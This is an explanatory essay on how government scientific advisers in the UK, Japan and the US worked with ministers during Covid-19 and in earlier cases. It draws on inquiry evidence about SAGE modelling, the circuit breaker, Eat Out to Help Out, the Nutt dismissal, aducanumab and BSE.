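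China's refusal is weak evidence for either explanation of the virus's origin. Grossman's reasoning about sellers' silence would support a laboratory accident only if an innocent government would have published. Chinese officials might expect embarrassment or demands for compensation whether the virus came from a laboratory or from a badly regulated wildlife trade. They may also dislike foreign inspection on principle.

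### Would more data have changed the decisions?

Several witnesses said the government already knew enough to be alarmed. On 10 March Ferguson asked the Downing Street officials at SAGE whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. Five days later he told Vallance and Whitty that his conclusions about the measures needed to protect intensive care held despite uncertainty about how severe the disease was and how many people each case infected. Medley, the co-chair of SPI-M-O, said officials had understood the modellers' fears for the health service even where SAGE's minutes did not record them (BBC News, *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*).

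Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that people could not grasp exponential growth. When 590 cases and 10 deaths had been reported, he said, they struggled to imagine how quickly small numbers would become very large. More accurate data might not have helped if the numbers were still small.

Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's at Imperial, managed to challenge the policy itself with the data available. The plan at the time was mitigation, which meant slowing the epidemic to lower its peak without stopping it. In a paper that SPI-M-O considered on 11 March, Riley argued for suppression, which meant forcing infections down. He expected frightened people to change their behaviour on their own, prolonging the epidemic for as long as 18 months, with between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths. Ferguson thought the historical record did not support such a long epidemic and that some of the other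 assumptions were hard to defend. Riley was right that mitigation would fail, but he had to rely on assumptions that a well-informed colleague could reasonably reject.

The assumption of mitigation also limited how much a better estimate of the doubling time could have helped. Ferguson explained that a government can introduce measures later under mitigation than under suppression, preferably a month or so before the peak. Until 13 March, SAGE discussed timing only on that basis. A correct estimate in February would have moved the expected peak and the measures earlier, but it would not by itself have shown that mitigation was the wrong aim.

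Some of the scientists' advice was wrong, so these points are not decisive. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported the inquiry's finding that government scientists underestimated how quickly the virus was spreading and at first advised against introducing restrictions too early. Vallance said that SAGE changed its advice because of the doubling time. Ferguson called 13 March pivotal, and said that day's SAGE meeting was tense because the first systematic hospital data were coming in and doubts about whether the country could go through with mitigation had come to a head. Because both happened at once, nobody can say how much the data contributed to the change of advice, but they probably brought it forward. Infections were doubling every three days, so even a small gain in time was valuable.

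Hallett's inquiry concluded that England would have had 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave if the lockdown had begun a week earlier. Johnston (2026) reported in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that the figure came from modelling by Ferguson's team, and that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdowns, accused the inquiry of presenting speculation as fact. The exact figure does depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved without a lockdown. It also estimates the effect of an earlier lockdown rather than of earlier data, which would have saved lives only if ministers had acted on them.

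Access alone could not have corrected the government's own mistakes. Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reported the inquiry's finding that all four UK governments had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020. Ministers had relied in part on what the inquiry called "misleading assurances" that the country was prepared. A panel with full access to the same assurances might also have been misled unless it had tested them, as Ferguson did when he asked about beds.

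In India, one group of scientists did have important data in time. Five scientists from a government consortium that sequenced virus samples later told Reuters that it had warned officials in early March 2021 about a new, more contagious variant. Huge election rallies and a religious festival went ahead in the following weeks. The virologist Shahid Jameel, who led the consortium's advisory group, resigned that May without giving officials a reason. Eastern Mirror noted that a week earlier he had written of "stubborn resistance to evidence-based policymaking".

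## What happens when advisers are not told the options or the aims?

Forecasting an epidemic more than a few weeks ahead requires a guess about government policy as well as data on the virus. Ministers may close schools or reopen restaurants during that time, and either would change how many people fall ill. Graham Medley, the academic co-chair of SPI-M-O, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, "We cannot make a policy-neutral model" (*Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023*, 2023). Modellers who do not know what the government might do, or when or why, have to make up their own assumptions about policy. Medley (2022) wrote in *A consensus of evidence* that assuming the government will do nothing is itself a strong assumption.

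### How a forecast depends on policy

Suppose 1,000 people a day are catching a virus and the number doubles every week. The government can impose one restriction, which would halve daily infections every two weeks. The modellers know all of this exactly, but not when the government will act.

| Assumed start of the restriction | Peak infections per day | Total infections over 12 weeks | Infections per day after 12 weeks |
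|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 weeks | 4,000 | 109,000 | 125 |
| After 4 weeks | 16,000 | 454,000 | 1,000 |
| After 6 weeks | 64,000 | 1.77 million | 8,000 |

The virus and the restriction are the same in every row, yet the highest peak is 16 times the lowest. If the modellers assumed no restriction, this simple model would give about 4 million infections a day by the twelfth week. That figure is far too high, because the virus would run short of people to infect long before then. A better model would account for this and for frightened people staying at home, but it would need further assumptions.

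An error in the data can matter less than an error about policy. If infections double every six days rather than seven, a restriction imposed after four weeks gives a peak of about 25,000 a day instead of 16,000. Getting the restriction's start date wrong by two weeks changes the peak by a factor of four.

Knowing why the government would act helps even more, because a panel with poor data can then make a much better forecast of the peak. Suppose the modellers learn that ministers will impose the restriction as soon as infections reach 10,000 a day. If ministers keep to that threshold and the restriction works at once, infections will peak at 10,000 a day whether they double every five days or every seven. The doubling time affects only the date of the peak, which is day 17 in the first case and day 23 in the second.

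The argument is weaker over short periods. Most of the people who will be in hospital in a fortnight already have the infection, so SPI-M-O could forecast two weeks ahead without making assumptions about future transmission. From September 2020 the group also made projections for three to six weeks ahead, which assumed that transmission would continue at its current rate. The modellers also did not have to predict policy to assess how well contact tracing or rapid tests worked. They needed to know the government's intentions mainly for scenarios covering several months, the ones a government would use to choose a strategy.

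### Advice without an aim

A panel with a complete list of options still cannot tell from it which outcome the government would prefer. Medley gave the inquiry an example in which one intervention saves 1,000 lives, all from one group, and another saves 500 from a cross-section of society. Some people might prefer to save the 500. A modeller can work out who would benefit from each intervention, but ministers have to decide how much that matters. Medley said that nobody had ever asked SPI-M to model outcomes for different groups, so its members had never developed the models.

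Modellers state an aim precisely as an objective function, which is the quantity a policy is meant to make as large or as small as possible. Politicians had understandable reasons not to publish one in 2020, because it would have shown how many deaths they would accept to keep businesses open. Counsel to the inquiry pointed out that the government was known to want to save the NHS, and asked whether that aim was too broad for the modellers to work with. Medley said it was. A government could protect hospitals with a short lockdown, with repeated ones, or by holding infections down until a vaccine arrived, and these would have very different consequences over the whole epidemic.

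Members of SPI-M-O repeatedly asked who was estimating the damage restrictions did to the economy, education and mental health. Medley said officials had assured him the work was being done. Neither he nor Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist in the group, ever found out who was doing it.

openDemocracy's *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’* reported that the government had withheld this kind of information. Medley's evidence also allows a less deliberate explanation, which is that ministers had no settled aim to share. The plan they inherited was to let a pandemic pass through the country in a single wave. Medley doubted that they would keep to it once they faced the deaths involved, but he saw no sign of another plan, and he described the strategy of February and March 2020 as made "on the hoof". A right to see the government's aims would have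 been of little use to the modellers if ministers had not yet chosen any.

The problem also affects preparations for the next pandemic. After SPI-M-O stood down in 2022, the health department asked SPI-M whether to buy influenza vaccines in advance. Medley said the vaccines' value depended on whether a future government would lock down to stop an outbreak, which SPI-M did not know.

### Why the modellers were slow to study lockdown

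Hallett found that participants in the advisory groups did not always understand the government's aims. The government had not clearly stated its objectives or its "red lines", meaning the measures it would refuse to consider. She concluded that this made the groups' advice less useful and made the groups conservative about which measures they modelled. She cited John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, who told the inquiry that SPI-M-O had been slow to model lockdown in detail because he was not sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. He thought the group should have spent more time on them in early March 2020.

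Ministers imposed a lockdown later that month. If officials had told the modellers in February that a lockdown was out of the question, someone could have disputed it. When scientists only guess that the government has ruled out an option, the guess is harder to dispute, and it can delay work that nobody in government has decided to stop.

Officials asked the modellers about closing schools, which frustrated some members, who thought by February that the virus threatened care homes more than schools. According to Medley, officials did not ask about alternatives to the existing strategy. Anthony Costello, a professor of global health and a prominent critic of the government's response, also complained that the government had asked the modellers to look only at slowing the spread, according to a summary of his evidence by NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts. It did not ask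 them to model the testing, tracing and isolation that several East Asian countries were using.

David Halpern, a behavioural scientist who advised Downing Street, blamed the modellers' own beliefs. In a note from September 2020, which counsel put to Medley, he recalled a SAGE meeting in the second week of March. Someone asked the modellers how certain they were that China and other Asian countries would have major second waves. Medley said 100 per cent, and his colleagues agreed. Halpern described this view as doctrine and said it had kept suppression off the agenda.

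Medley told the inquiry that he had been right, because the virus did return in every country. But the prospect of a second wave is a poor reason not to stop the first if a vaccine might arrive in between, and Medley accepted that suppressing the virus until vaccination had been critical to the outcome.

Both explanations are probably partly true. Modellers who doubted that suppression could last had little reason to find out whether ministers would consider it. They were also free to study lockdown without being asked. Hallett noted that much of SPI-M-O's research was uncommissioned, and Steven Riley had argued for suppression in his paper by 11 March. If ministers had said clearly that they would consider a lockdown, that would have removed Edmunds's reason for hesitating, but it might not have persuaded colleagues who thought a lockdown would only postpone the problem.

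### Too many questions

The government could also ask for too much. Vallance told the inquiry that the government's questions were often too detailed for the available evidence, and that requests to model very specific scenarios had overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Ten measures that can each be on or off make 1,024 possible packages to model, even if their start dates are fixed.

A panel that knows the aim can ignore most of those packages and look for one that would work. If it isn't told the aim and receives the packages one at a time, it may answer every question correctly without noticing that none of them would achieve what ministers want. Vallance and Whitty knew the Prime Minister's goals, so they could warn in October 2020 that the three-tier system's minimum measures were too weak.

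By contrast, Hallett reported that some requests to NERVTAG were too broad, and that early requests to the behavioural scientists in SPI-B were sometimes vague. The scientists had to clarify or rewrite these questions before they could start, which delayed their advice. Departments also sent requests directly to the sub-groups instead of through SAGE. Catherine Noakes, an engineer who chaired the group on how the virus spread through buildings and other environments, recalled almost impossible deadlines from the Cabinet Office. Whitty thought that senior scientists and policymakers should have worked together from an early stage to sort the requests.

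A panel that relies on requests can also be left idle. SPI-M normally met about six times a year, but Medley thought it had met only once in 2019. Officials told him they were busy preparing for Brexit.

### What changed in the winter of 2020 to 2021

In May 2020, responsibility for requesting advice moved to the Covid-19 Taskforce, a new unit in the Cabinet Office. That summer, the Taskforce and the Government Office for Science set up a better system for sorting and tracking requests. From December, the head of the Taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings, which Hallett said gave the scientists a better understanding of which policies were conceivable.

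Medley dated the improvement to January 2021. He said the modellers had not known until then what outcome the government would have found tolerable for 2020. Afterwards they understood, although perhaps nobody told them directly, that the government wanted to get through the next six months without another major surge. Matt Keeling, a modeller at the University of Warwick, also told the inquiry that good dialogue began only in early 2021.

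Officials had attended SPI-M-O meetings long before this. Medley recalled that once the meetings moved online in March 2020, the people listening in from across government outnumbered everyone else. But people who knew the policy did not start discussing it with the modellers until the winter.

Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, did much to make this possible. She had become the group's other co-chair in March 2020, and as a government employee she could talk to officials in ways that Medley could not. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that she was a go-between. From January 2021 she often attended Taskforce meetings to answer questions about the models, and she arranged for two members of SPI-M-O to work part-time at the Taskforce.

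The modellers used their new knowledge when they advised ministers on lifting England's third lockdown. They recommended removing restrictions slowly, with several weeks between steps, so that the effect of each step would show in the data before the next decision. They also asked for the dates in advance. In February 2021 the government published a plan with four steps at least five weeks apart. The modellers then knew which row of the earlier table to calculate, and they put the dates into their scenarios.

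Several other things had changed by then:

- Vaccination began in December 2020, the same month that the head of the Taskforce started attending. It gave ministers an aim that was easy to explain, which was to avoid a surge while people were getting their injections.
- England was in lockdown from early January. Ministers were deciding how fast to lift restrictions, so they could set their own timetable, whereas in March 2020 they had been racing a growing epidemic.
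- The modellers had far better data than in the first wave and a year of practice at working together.

The timing helps a little to separate these causes. Data and the handling of requests had both improved by the autumn of 2020, yet the government still prepared the three-tier system without asking SAGE about it. That suggests neither improvement was enough without the dialogue. But the timing doesn't separate the effect of the dialogue from that of the vaccines, and Medley wrote that vaccination had substantially changed the context for any strategy. The witnesses who praised the dialogue had also asked for it. Medley said it made the evidence more relevant to decisions, which is a more modest claim than saying it made the forecasts more accurate or the decisions better.

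Closer contact with officials also exposes scientists to pressure. Medley wrote that some critics had accused policymakers of shaping the evidence to suit their plans, while others had accused modellers of using it to promote their own. He dismissed both accusations, partly because he thought they contradicted each other, though both could be true on different occasions. He also thought that a group outside government can agree more easily on what is uncertain if its members have few preconceptions about what ministers want. Edmunds's evidence shows that it is difficult to protect scientists in this way, because they will guess what ministers want if nobody tells them.

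### Eat Out to Help Out

The advisers did not know that the Treasury was considering the restaurant discount it introduced in the summer of 2020. The government paid half the cost of food and soft drinks, up to £10 a person, for people who ate in on Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays in August. Witnesses told the Covid-19 Inquiry that nobody had asked Whitty, Vallance or SAGE for advice or an analysis of the health risks, openDemocracy reported. Vallance and Matt Hancock, the health secretary, both said they learned of the scheme on the day the government announced it, according to BBC News. The inquiry later found that the government had devised the scheme without any scientific advice, BBC News reported.

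Restaurant bookings on the discount days rose by more than half compared with the previous August, according to OpenTable figures cited by BBC News. Whitty privately called the scheme "eat out to help out the virus", and Vallance thought it was highly likely to have increased deaths.

Thiemo Fetzer, an economist at the University of Warwick, estimated that the scheme accounted for 8 to 17 per cent of new clusters of infection during August and early September 2020. He compared areas where more and fewer people had used the discount. Because busy areas might have had more infections anyway, he also used rainfall at mealtimes, which kept some people at home for reasons unrelated to the virus. His figures are for detected clusters, so they are only a rough guide to the number of infections.

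If the scheme did account for 8 to 17 per cent of infections by the end of August, and infections were doubling every two weeks, it would have brought the second wave forward by about two to four days. The extra growth before the next restrictions would have meant more deaths, but a shift of a few days is far too small to explain the whole wave. Other European countries had second waves that autumn without this scheme.

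Rishi Sunak, who had proposed the scheme as chancellor, defended it at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in December 2023. He said it had protected jobs whose loss would have been devastating, and denied that it had caused the second wave. He also pointed out that nearly a month had passed between the announcement on 8 July and the first discounted meals on 3 August. He said the scientists had ample opportunity to raise concerns with ministers in that time but did not.

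The last argument is partly fair, because the advisers learned of the policy while the government could still have changed it. But the Government Office for Science held that it would have been improper for them to object once ministers had approved it, and the scientists did not think it their place to do so. Since ministers had not asked them beforehand, there was no point at which they would have given a warning.

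Ministers could have consulted scientists earlier without abandoning the scheme. An adviser who had seen a draft could have asked whether the discount might cover takeaway meals or only outdoor tables. Either change would have supported restaurants with less risk of infection. Ministers might have refused, but they would at least have compared the alternatives. Once the scheme was announced, the scientists could only accept or oppose a popular policy.

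### Japan's Expert Meeting and Go To Travel

In February 2020, Japan's government set up an Expert Meeting, a panel mainly of infectious disease specialists, to give it medical advice. Within days the panel was also addressing the public. On 24 February it published its own statement that the next one or two weeks would be critical, and its members went on to hold frequent press conferences and recommend changes in daily life. They later explained that they had felt a duty to speak because the situation was urgent.

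By June many people believed that the panel was making policy. On 24 June its leaders, including the vice-chair, Shigeru Omi, told reporters that they might have given that impression, and asked the government to define its role and the panel's more clearly. While they were speaking, the minister in charge of the response announced elsewhere that he would abolish the panel. The government had not told its advisers of this decision, and Omi learned of it from a reporter's question. The members had wanted a reorganisation, so the abolition was not simply a punishment for speaking out.

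A new subcommittee, chaired by Omi, replaced the panel in July. It had a firmer legal basis and included economists and a representative of local government, so it could consider the economic side of a policy, which SPI-M-O could not. Almost immediately it had to consider Go To Travel, a subsidy of up to half the cost of a holiday within Japan. The government had brought the launch forward to 22 July even though infections were rising in Tokyo. On 16 July it presented the subcommittee with a plan that left Tokyo out, and the subcommittee accepted it. Omi later told parliament that he had asked the government to take more time over the decision, and that it had not.

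The Japanese advisers, unlike their British counterparts, therefore saw the option before the launch, but only by six days. Asami Anzai and Hiroshi Nishiura, two epidemiologists, later found that travel-related cases were about one and a half times as frequent just after the launch as in an earlier period, but they could not establish that the campaign caused the increase. Yoshihide Suga, who became prime minister in September, maintained that there was no evidence the campaign had spread the virus.

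The subcommittee had more influence when it made its objection public. On 20 November, with infections rising again, it called on the government to reconsider the campaign in the worst-affected areas. Suga announced a partial suspension the next day, and Sapporo and Osaka were the first cities to drop out. The campaign continued in most of the country until 28 December.

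## What happens when advisers are not told the reasons?

SAGE's scientists seldom learned how ministers had used their advice. Lucy Yardley, a psychologist who co-chaired the behavioural group SPI-B, told the Covid-19 Inquiry it was "almost entirely a matter of guesswork" which decisions the advice had affected, and why. Her co-chair, James Rubin, said advice often seemed to disappear into a black hole. The Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, found that information flowed only from SAGE to the government.

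Advisers elsewhere in Britain had the same complaint. Several members of the Scottish government's advisory group told the inquiry that they received little feedback. Chris Williams, an epidemiologist who advised the Welsh government, said he could tell a piece of work was finished mainly because officials stopped asking about it.

### The case for keeping reasons from scientists

Whitty and Vallance deliberately kept ministers' private discussions from SAGE, and Hallett accepted that this helped to protect the advice from outside influence. A scientist who knows that the prime minister hates the idea of a lockdown may soften a warning without noticing. Ministers may also speak more freely to a chief adviser who will not repeat their doubts to SAGE, whose meeting on 21 September 2020 had 51 attendees.

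The worry that ministers' reasons will influence scientific advice applies mainly to reasons that scientists hear before they write it. If they hear on Friday why ministers rejected Monday's paper, they cannot change that paper to suit ministers. But SAGE was meeting every week that autumn, so the reasons for one decision could also influence the next piece of advice.

Ministers' reasons can usefully influence what scientists study. If ministers turned down a measure because they doubted that people would obey it, the behavioural scientists should study whether people would, but the modellers should not change their estimate of how fast the virus is spreading. Officials could help scientists keep these questions separate by telling them what ministers had assumed and were trying to achieve, but not who had argued for what in private.

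The protection was also incomplete, because Whitty and Vallance knew what ministers thought and signed off SAGE's minutes. Nothing suggests that they changed the wording to suit ministers, but the arrangement depended on their integrity, as it would have if they had passed the reasons on.

Hallett thought the lack of feedback demotivated scientists and made it hard for them to learn whether they could improve their advice. Ministers were also at a disadvantage because they rarely questioned the scientists directly. She recommended that lead officials tell advisory groups how the government uses their work. Vallance conceded that he and Whitty could have told the sub-groups more.

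### The short lockdown of September 2020

By 10 September 2020 infections in Britain were rising quickly, and SAGE compared the situation to early February. A week later it raised the idea of a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown with a fixed end. It estimated from modelling that two weeks of restrictions like those of late May could delay the epidemic by about four weeks.

Vallance (2023) explained in *Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance* that SAGE expected a single circuit breaker to buy time and reduce infections to a level at which contact tracing worked better, but not to prevent a serious second wave. Longer-lasting measures or more circuit breakers would have to follow. The alternative was to wait until more people were infected and then impose wider restrictions for longer.

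On 21 September SAGE put the circuit breaker at the top of a shortlist of five measures for ministers to consider introducing immediately. The others were working from home, a ban on visiting other households, the closure of pubs, restaurants, gyms and hairdressers, and online teaching at universities. The *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) also gave ministers some grounds for disagreeing, because they describe the evidence on individual measures as generally weak and leave the economic damage to a separate analysis under the Chief Economist.

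Downing Street was already leaning towards something milder before SAGE agreed its shortlist on 21 September. According to an email that Vallance cites, sent the previous evening, the Covid-19 Taskforce was to prepare a paper on a 10pm curfew and a package of relatively mild measures.

VICE's *uk coronavirus restrictions likely to go further minister admits* noted that the government advised people to work from home the day after SAGE met. On 24 September the government introduced a curfew for pubs and restaurants, which its advisers did not think would be enough. By mid-October a survey of people's daily contacts had found no significant effect from the curfew. Ministers then tried the three-tier system, and on 31 October they announced a second national lockdown.

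### Looking for the reason

On 12 October, three weeks after SAGE proposed a two-week lockdown, Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told the House of Commons why he opposed another national lockdown. He said an extended lockdown of indefinite length would deprive children of their education and damage the economy that paid for the health service. That was a reason for rejecting a different policy from the one SAGE had proposed, though Johnson may have doubted that a lockdown would end after two weeks, especially since SAGE had warned that other measures would have to follow.

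Johnson (2023) gave the inquiry another reason in *Written Statement of Boris Johnson*, recalling that he had wanted to give the "rule of six" a chance to work. This ban on most gatherings of more than six people had begun on 14 September. He also wrote that he greatly respected the modeller John Edmunds, who was calling for fast and large measures, but had always placed him at the gloomier end of the spectrum.

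When the inquiry asked Vallance why Johnson had refused the circuit breaker, he said he could not answer. He was sure that economic factors had played a part, because the Treasury opposed further restrictions, and he believed that backbench MPs had put Johnson under pressure. So even if Vallance, who chaired SAGE, had told its scientists everything he had heard, they might still not have learned the reason.

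On 20 September, two of the scientists, Edmunds and Angela McLean, put their case to Johnson directly. He also heard from the Oxford academics Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan, who favoured fewer restrictions, and from Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. Johnson remembered questioning all of them closely. McLean did not remember him saying anything in response to the call for a circuit breaker, according to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*. Johnson wrote that the sceptics had seemed to agree with SAGE when he pressed them, and that the meeting had given him more confidence in the scientific advice, which makes his decision harder to explain.

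### What the scientists could say afterwards

| SAGE meeting | Advice | Minutes published |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | An early and comprehensive response would work better and might be shorter | 23 October |
| 17 September | A two-week circuit breaker could delay the epidemic by about four weeks | 30 October |
| 21 September | Consider five measures for immediate introduction | 12 October |
| 24 September | Further measures will be necessary if the current ones do not stop the growth | 30 October |

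The most important minutes came out on the day Johnson announced the three tiers. Civil Service World's *Ministers accused of 'ignoring own advisers' after rejecting SAGE call* reported the reaction the next day. SAGE's scientists could now point to a public record showing that they had recommended much stronger measures than the government had taken.

SAGE's advisers could not show that ministers had made a mistake. SAGE had told ministers to weigh the economic harm, so a minister who rejected its shortlist might have been following that advice. Nobody outside government could check, because the economic advice was not public as SAGE's was. The BBC reported that Vallance complained to the inquiry about this lack of transparency.

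The delay in publishing the advice also mattered. On 1 October SAGE estimated that infections were doubling every 8 to 14 days. At that rate they would grow roughly three- to sixfold in the three weeks between the advice of 21 September and its publication. The minutes of 17 and 24 September appeared only on the day before the government announced the lockdown.

When ministers did follow the scientists, they explained their decisions more readily. In the announcement of 31 October, they said the NHS was weeks from being overwhelmed, which Vallance considered a fair summary. But they also supported their case with draft worst-case scenarios, which Hallett noted were not predictions. Critics later attacked the modellers because the scenarios had not come true. Because ministers had used the scenarios publicly, the modellers could at least see how the government was using their work and object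 to it.

Witnesses disagree about how much harm was done by refusing the circuit breaker. Dunton reported the inquiry's conclusion that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have made the second lockdown shorter and less severe, and might conceivably have avoided it. Vallance did not believe that a circuit breaker in mid-September would have avoided the lockdown on its own.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

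In May 2008 the British government decided to move cannabis from class C to class B, which carries heavier penalties. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a standing body that Parliament created in 1971, had reviewed the evidence, and most of its members wanted the drug to stay in class C.

Jacqui Smith, the home secretary, gave her reasons in public. She was worried about stronger strains of cannabis whose long-term effects were uncertain, and preferred to err on the side of caution. She had also considered public perception and the consequences for policing. The council therefore knew much more about this decision than SAGE knew about the circuit breaker. It could see that she gave more weight to uncertainty than it did and thought a drug's class should reflect more than its measured harm, but that she was not denying its main findings.

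David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist who became the council's chair later that year, publicly criticised the decision on cannabis. In a July 2009 lecture, which a research centre at King's College London published that October, he argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. He also doubted that frightening young people would stop them using drugs.

Alan Johnson, by then home secretary, dismissed Nutt on 30 October 2009. Johnson wrote to the *Guardian* that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Five other members of the council resigned within a fortnight.

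Nutt's ranking of harms was clearly a matter for a scientific adviser. So was his doubt about whether frightening young people works, because part of the case for putting a drug in a higher class is that it deters them. Whether the law should punish people strictly in proportion to a drug's harm is a question for Parliament. Nutt discussed all three in one lecture, and a minister who wanted to call him a campaigner could point to his remarks on punishment. Knowing the government's reasons had helped Nutt argue against them, but it did not protect his position.

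The government responded to the row with its *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010). The principles leave advisers free to speak publicly about their advice, even when it appears to conflict with policy. They also say that ministers should explain their decisions publicly, particularly when those decisions go against the advice. An earlier draft had asked advisers and ministers to work towards a shared position, which scientists opposed as a threat to their independence. The final version dropped that phrase but still asks both sides not to undermine mutual trust, and a future minister could use that requirement against an outspoken adviser.

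The most useful principle for checking policy is that a minister who is inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair before making the final decision. The chair can then hear the reason and answer it while the minister can still change course. But the principles do not place ministers under a statutory duty to respond, and they were already ten years old when SAGE proposed the circuit breaker. Johnson discussed the advice with SAGE's chair before rejecting it, but the chair still could not say why Johnson had done so.

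### Aducanumab and the question nobody asked

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medicines in the United States, often consults panels of outside experts. On 6 November 2020 it asked one about aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The panel had detailed evidence from the drug's trials.

Biogen had stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested that they would fail. When it analysed more complete data, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined somewhat more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. The FDA put four questions to a vote:

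| Question, in simplified form | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the positive trial, viewed on its own, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a small earlier trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the evidence, is it reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

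The FDA still approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which allows it to rely on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement or other sign that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA decided that removing it was reasonably likely to slow patients' decline.

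The FDA had not asked the panel about this. The third question came close, but it was about the drug's effect on the disease process, and a drug can change that without helping the patient. At the meeting, an FDA official had told the panel that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate. Three panel members resigned within days of the approval.

Ten panel members rejected one argument for approval, but the FDA then relied on another, the surrogate, so their votes do not prove that the agency was wrong. The FDA published its reasoning, which let scientists see where the disagreement lay. Part of it was factual, because several earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed to help patients. The rest concerned how much uncertainty to accept for people with a fatal disease and few treatments. The panel could have advised on the factual part, and might have voted against the surrogate too, but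 it did not learn that the question mattered until seven months after its meeting.

Later evidence gave the FDA's argument some support. In June 2023 another FDA panel voted 6 to 0 that a trial had confirmed the benefit of lecanemab, a different drug that also removes amyloid. Biogen gave up aducanumab in 2024, before its confirmatory trial had finished, so it is still unclear whether that drug helped patients.

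### What a written reason is good for

If Downing Street had sent SAGE a short note in late September 2020 explaining why it had rejected the circuit breaker, the scientists' best reply would have depended on the reasons in it.

| Possible reason | What SAGE could have done |
|---|---|
| The rule of six may be enough | Dispute this as a matter of fact, and propose a date for checking the results |
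| A lockdown would do too much economic damage | Ask whether the estimate included the damage from uncontrolled infection, and otherwise leave the choice to ministers |
| People would not obey it | Ask the behavioural scientists for evidence |
| Two weeks would turn into two months | Set out what would have to follow the circuit breaker, and for how long |
| Backbench MPs would rebel | Nothing, except to repeat what delay would cost |

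The first reason, which Johnson gave in 2023, was the easiest to test. On 17 September SAGE advised that single measures were highly unlikely to stop the growth of infections. Vallance was confident that he had told Johnson the rule of six would not be enough, although SAGE gave no specific advice on it. A minister could still have chosen to wait for results. If he had put that decision in writing, he and the scientists could have agreed which figures would show that the rule had failed. The contact survey that reported by mid-October found that the rule of six and working from home had probably reduced contacts only a little.

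A written reason can also expose a misunderstanding. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson had struggled with the concept of doubling times. Johnson maintained that by September he understood the data much better. If Johnson had written down how fast he expected infections to grow under the milder measures, the scientists could have corrected any mistake.

The explanation has to be specific to be useful. Hallett found that ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The phrase did not show which advice they had followed or what else they had considered. It also made scientists look responsible for ministers' choices.

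Knowing the reasons for a decision also helps advisers with their next piece of work. If the FDA had told its panel in November 2020 that it might rely on amyloid, the members could have examined the failures of earlier drugs before the approval. SAGE could have looked for a cheaper package if told that cost was the obstacle, or for ways to persuade people to comply if told that compliance was. Without a reason, it could only repeat its advice more urgently, as it did several times that autumn.

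Ministers also need reasons from their advisers. The Phillips Inquiry into BSE examined the work of a group of four scientists, led by the zoologist Richard Southwood, that advised the government on the disease in 1988 and 1989. They judged the risk to people remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if the group was wrong. They also recommended keeping cattle offal out of baby food, but did not clearly explain why babies needed this protection and adults did not.

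Ministers and officials cited Southwood's report for years as if it had scientifically established that the risk was remote. The inquiry found that this conclusion had been a provisional opinion. A fuller account of the group's reasoning would have shown which assumptions it depended on, and officials could have reviewed them as new evidence came in.

Phillips therefore concluded that advisory committees should explain the reasoning behind their advice in terms a layperson can follow. He also wanted departments to check that the reasoning was sound, which meant employing enough scientists of their own.

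## Can publication and outside experts make up for lack of access?

Scientists with no access to government can still test its official advisers' papers if it publishes them. They can also form their own panel and study public data. They can speak without a minister's permission, but they don't see unpublished figures or the options ministers rejected.

### How SAGE's papers became public

Before Covid-19, the British government normally kept SAGE's minutes private until an emergency was over. The Cabinet Office did the same in early 2020, partly so that ministers could consider options in confidence. Most SAGE participants would have welcomed publication, according to Hallett. The government released a first batch of papers on 20 March and a second ten days later. On 4 May it named the participants who had agreed to be named, and on 29 May it published the minutes. It had never done this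 during an emergency, as *COVID-19 and science advice on the ‘Grand Stage’* points out. From then on it routinely published papers and minutes within two weeks of each meeting.

Many people had blamed ministers for locking down too late. *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency. SAGE and Covid‐19* observed that the first published minutes showed ministers had followed the scientific advice on timing. Readers could now look for mistakes in the advice. The minutes of 16 March, for example, gave the mistaken doubling time of five to six days. Any numerate reader could have compared it with the published case count and asked SAGE to explain the difference, but the minutes came out ten weeks too late for that to help. Even under the later two-week rule, they might not have appeared until 30 March, a week after the lockdown began.

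The rule also had an exception for papers "still under active policy consideration". Those are the papers outside critics most need, because they concern decisions that ministers can still change. But Stuart Wainwright, who directed the Government Office for Science from 2019 to 2023, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that publication had reduced the time ministers had to make decisions. That might justify holding a paper back for a few days, but hardly for two weeks in a fast-growing epidemic.

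Hallett found that the minutes, which recorded a consensus, also omitted minority opinions that could have been significant. Mark Woolhouse, one of the modellers, thought this gave policymakers too few options. Whitty replied that he and Vallance had described the range of opinion to ministers in person, but outside readers did not hear those briefings.

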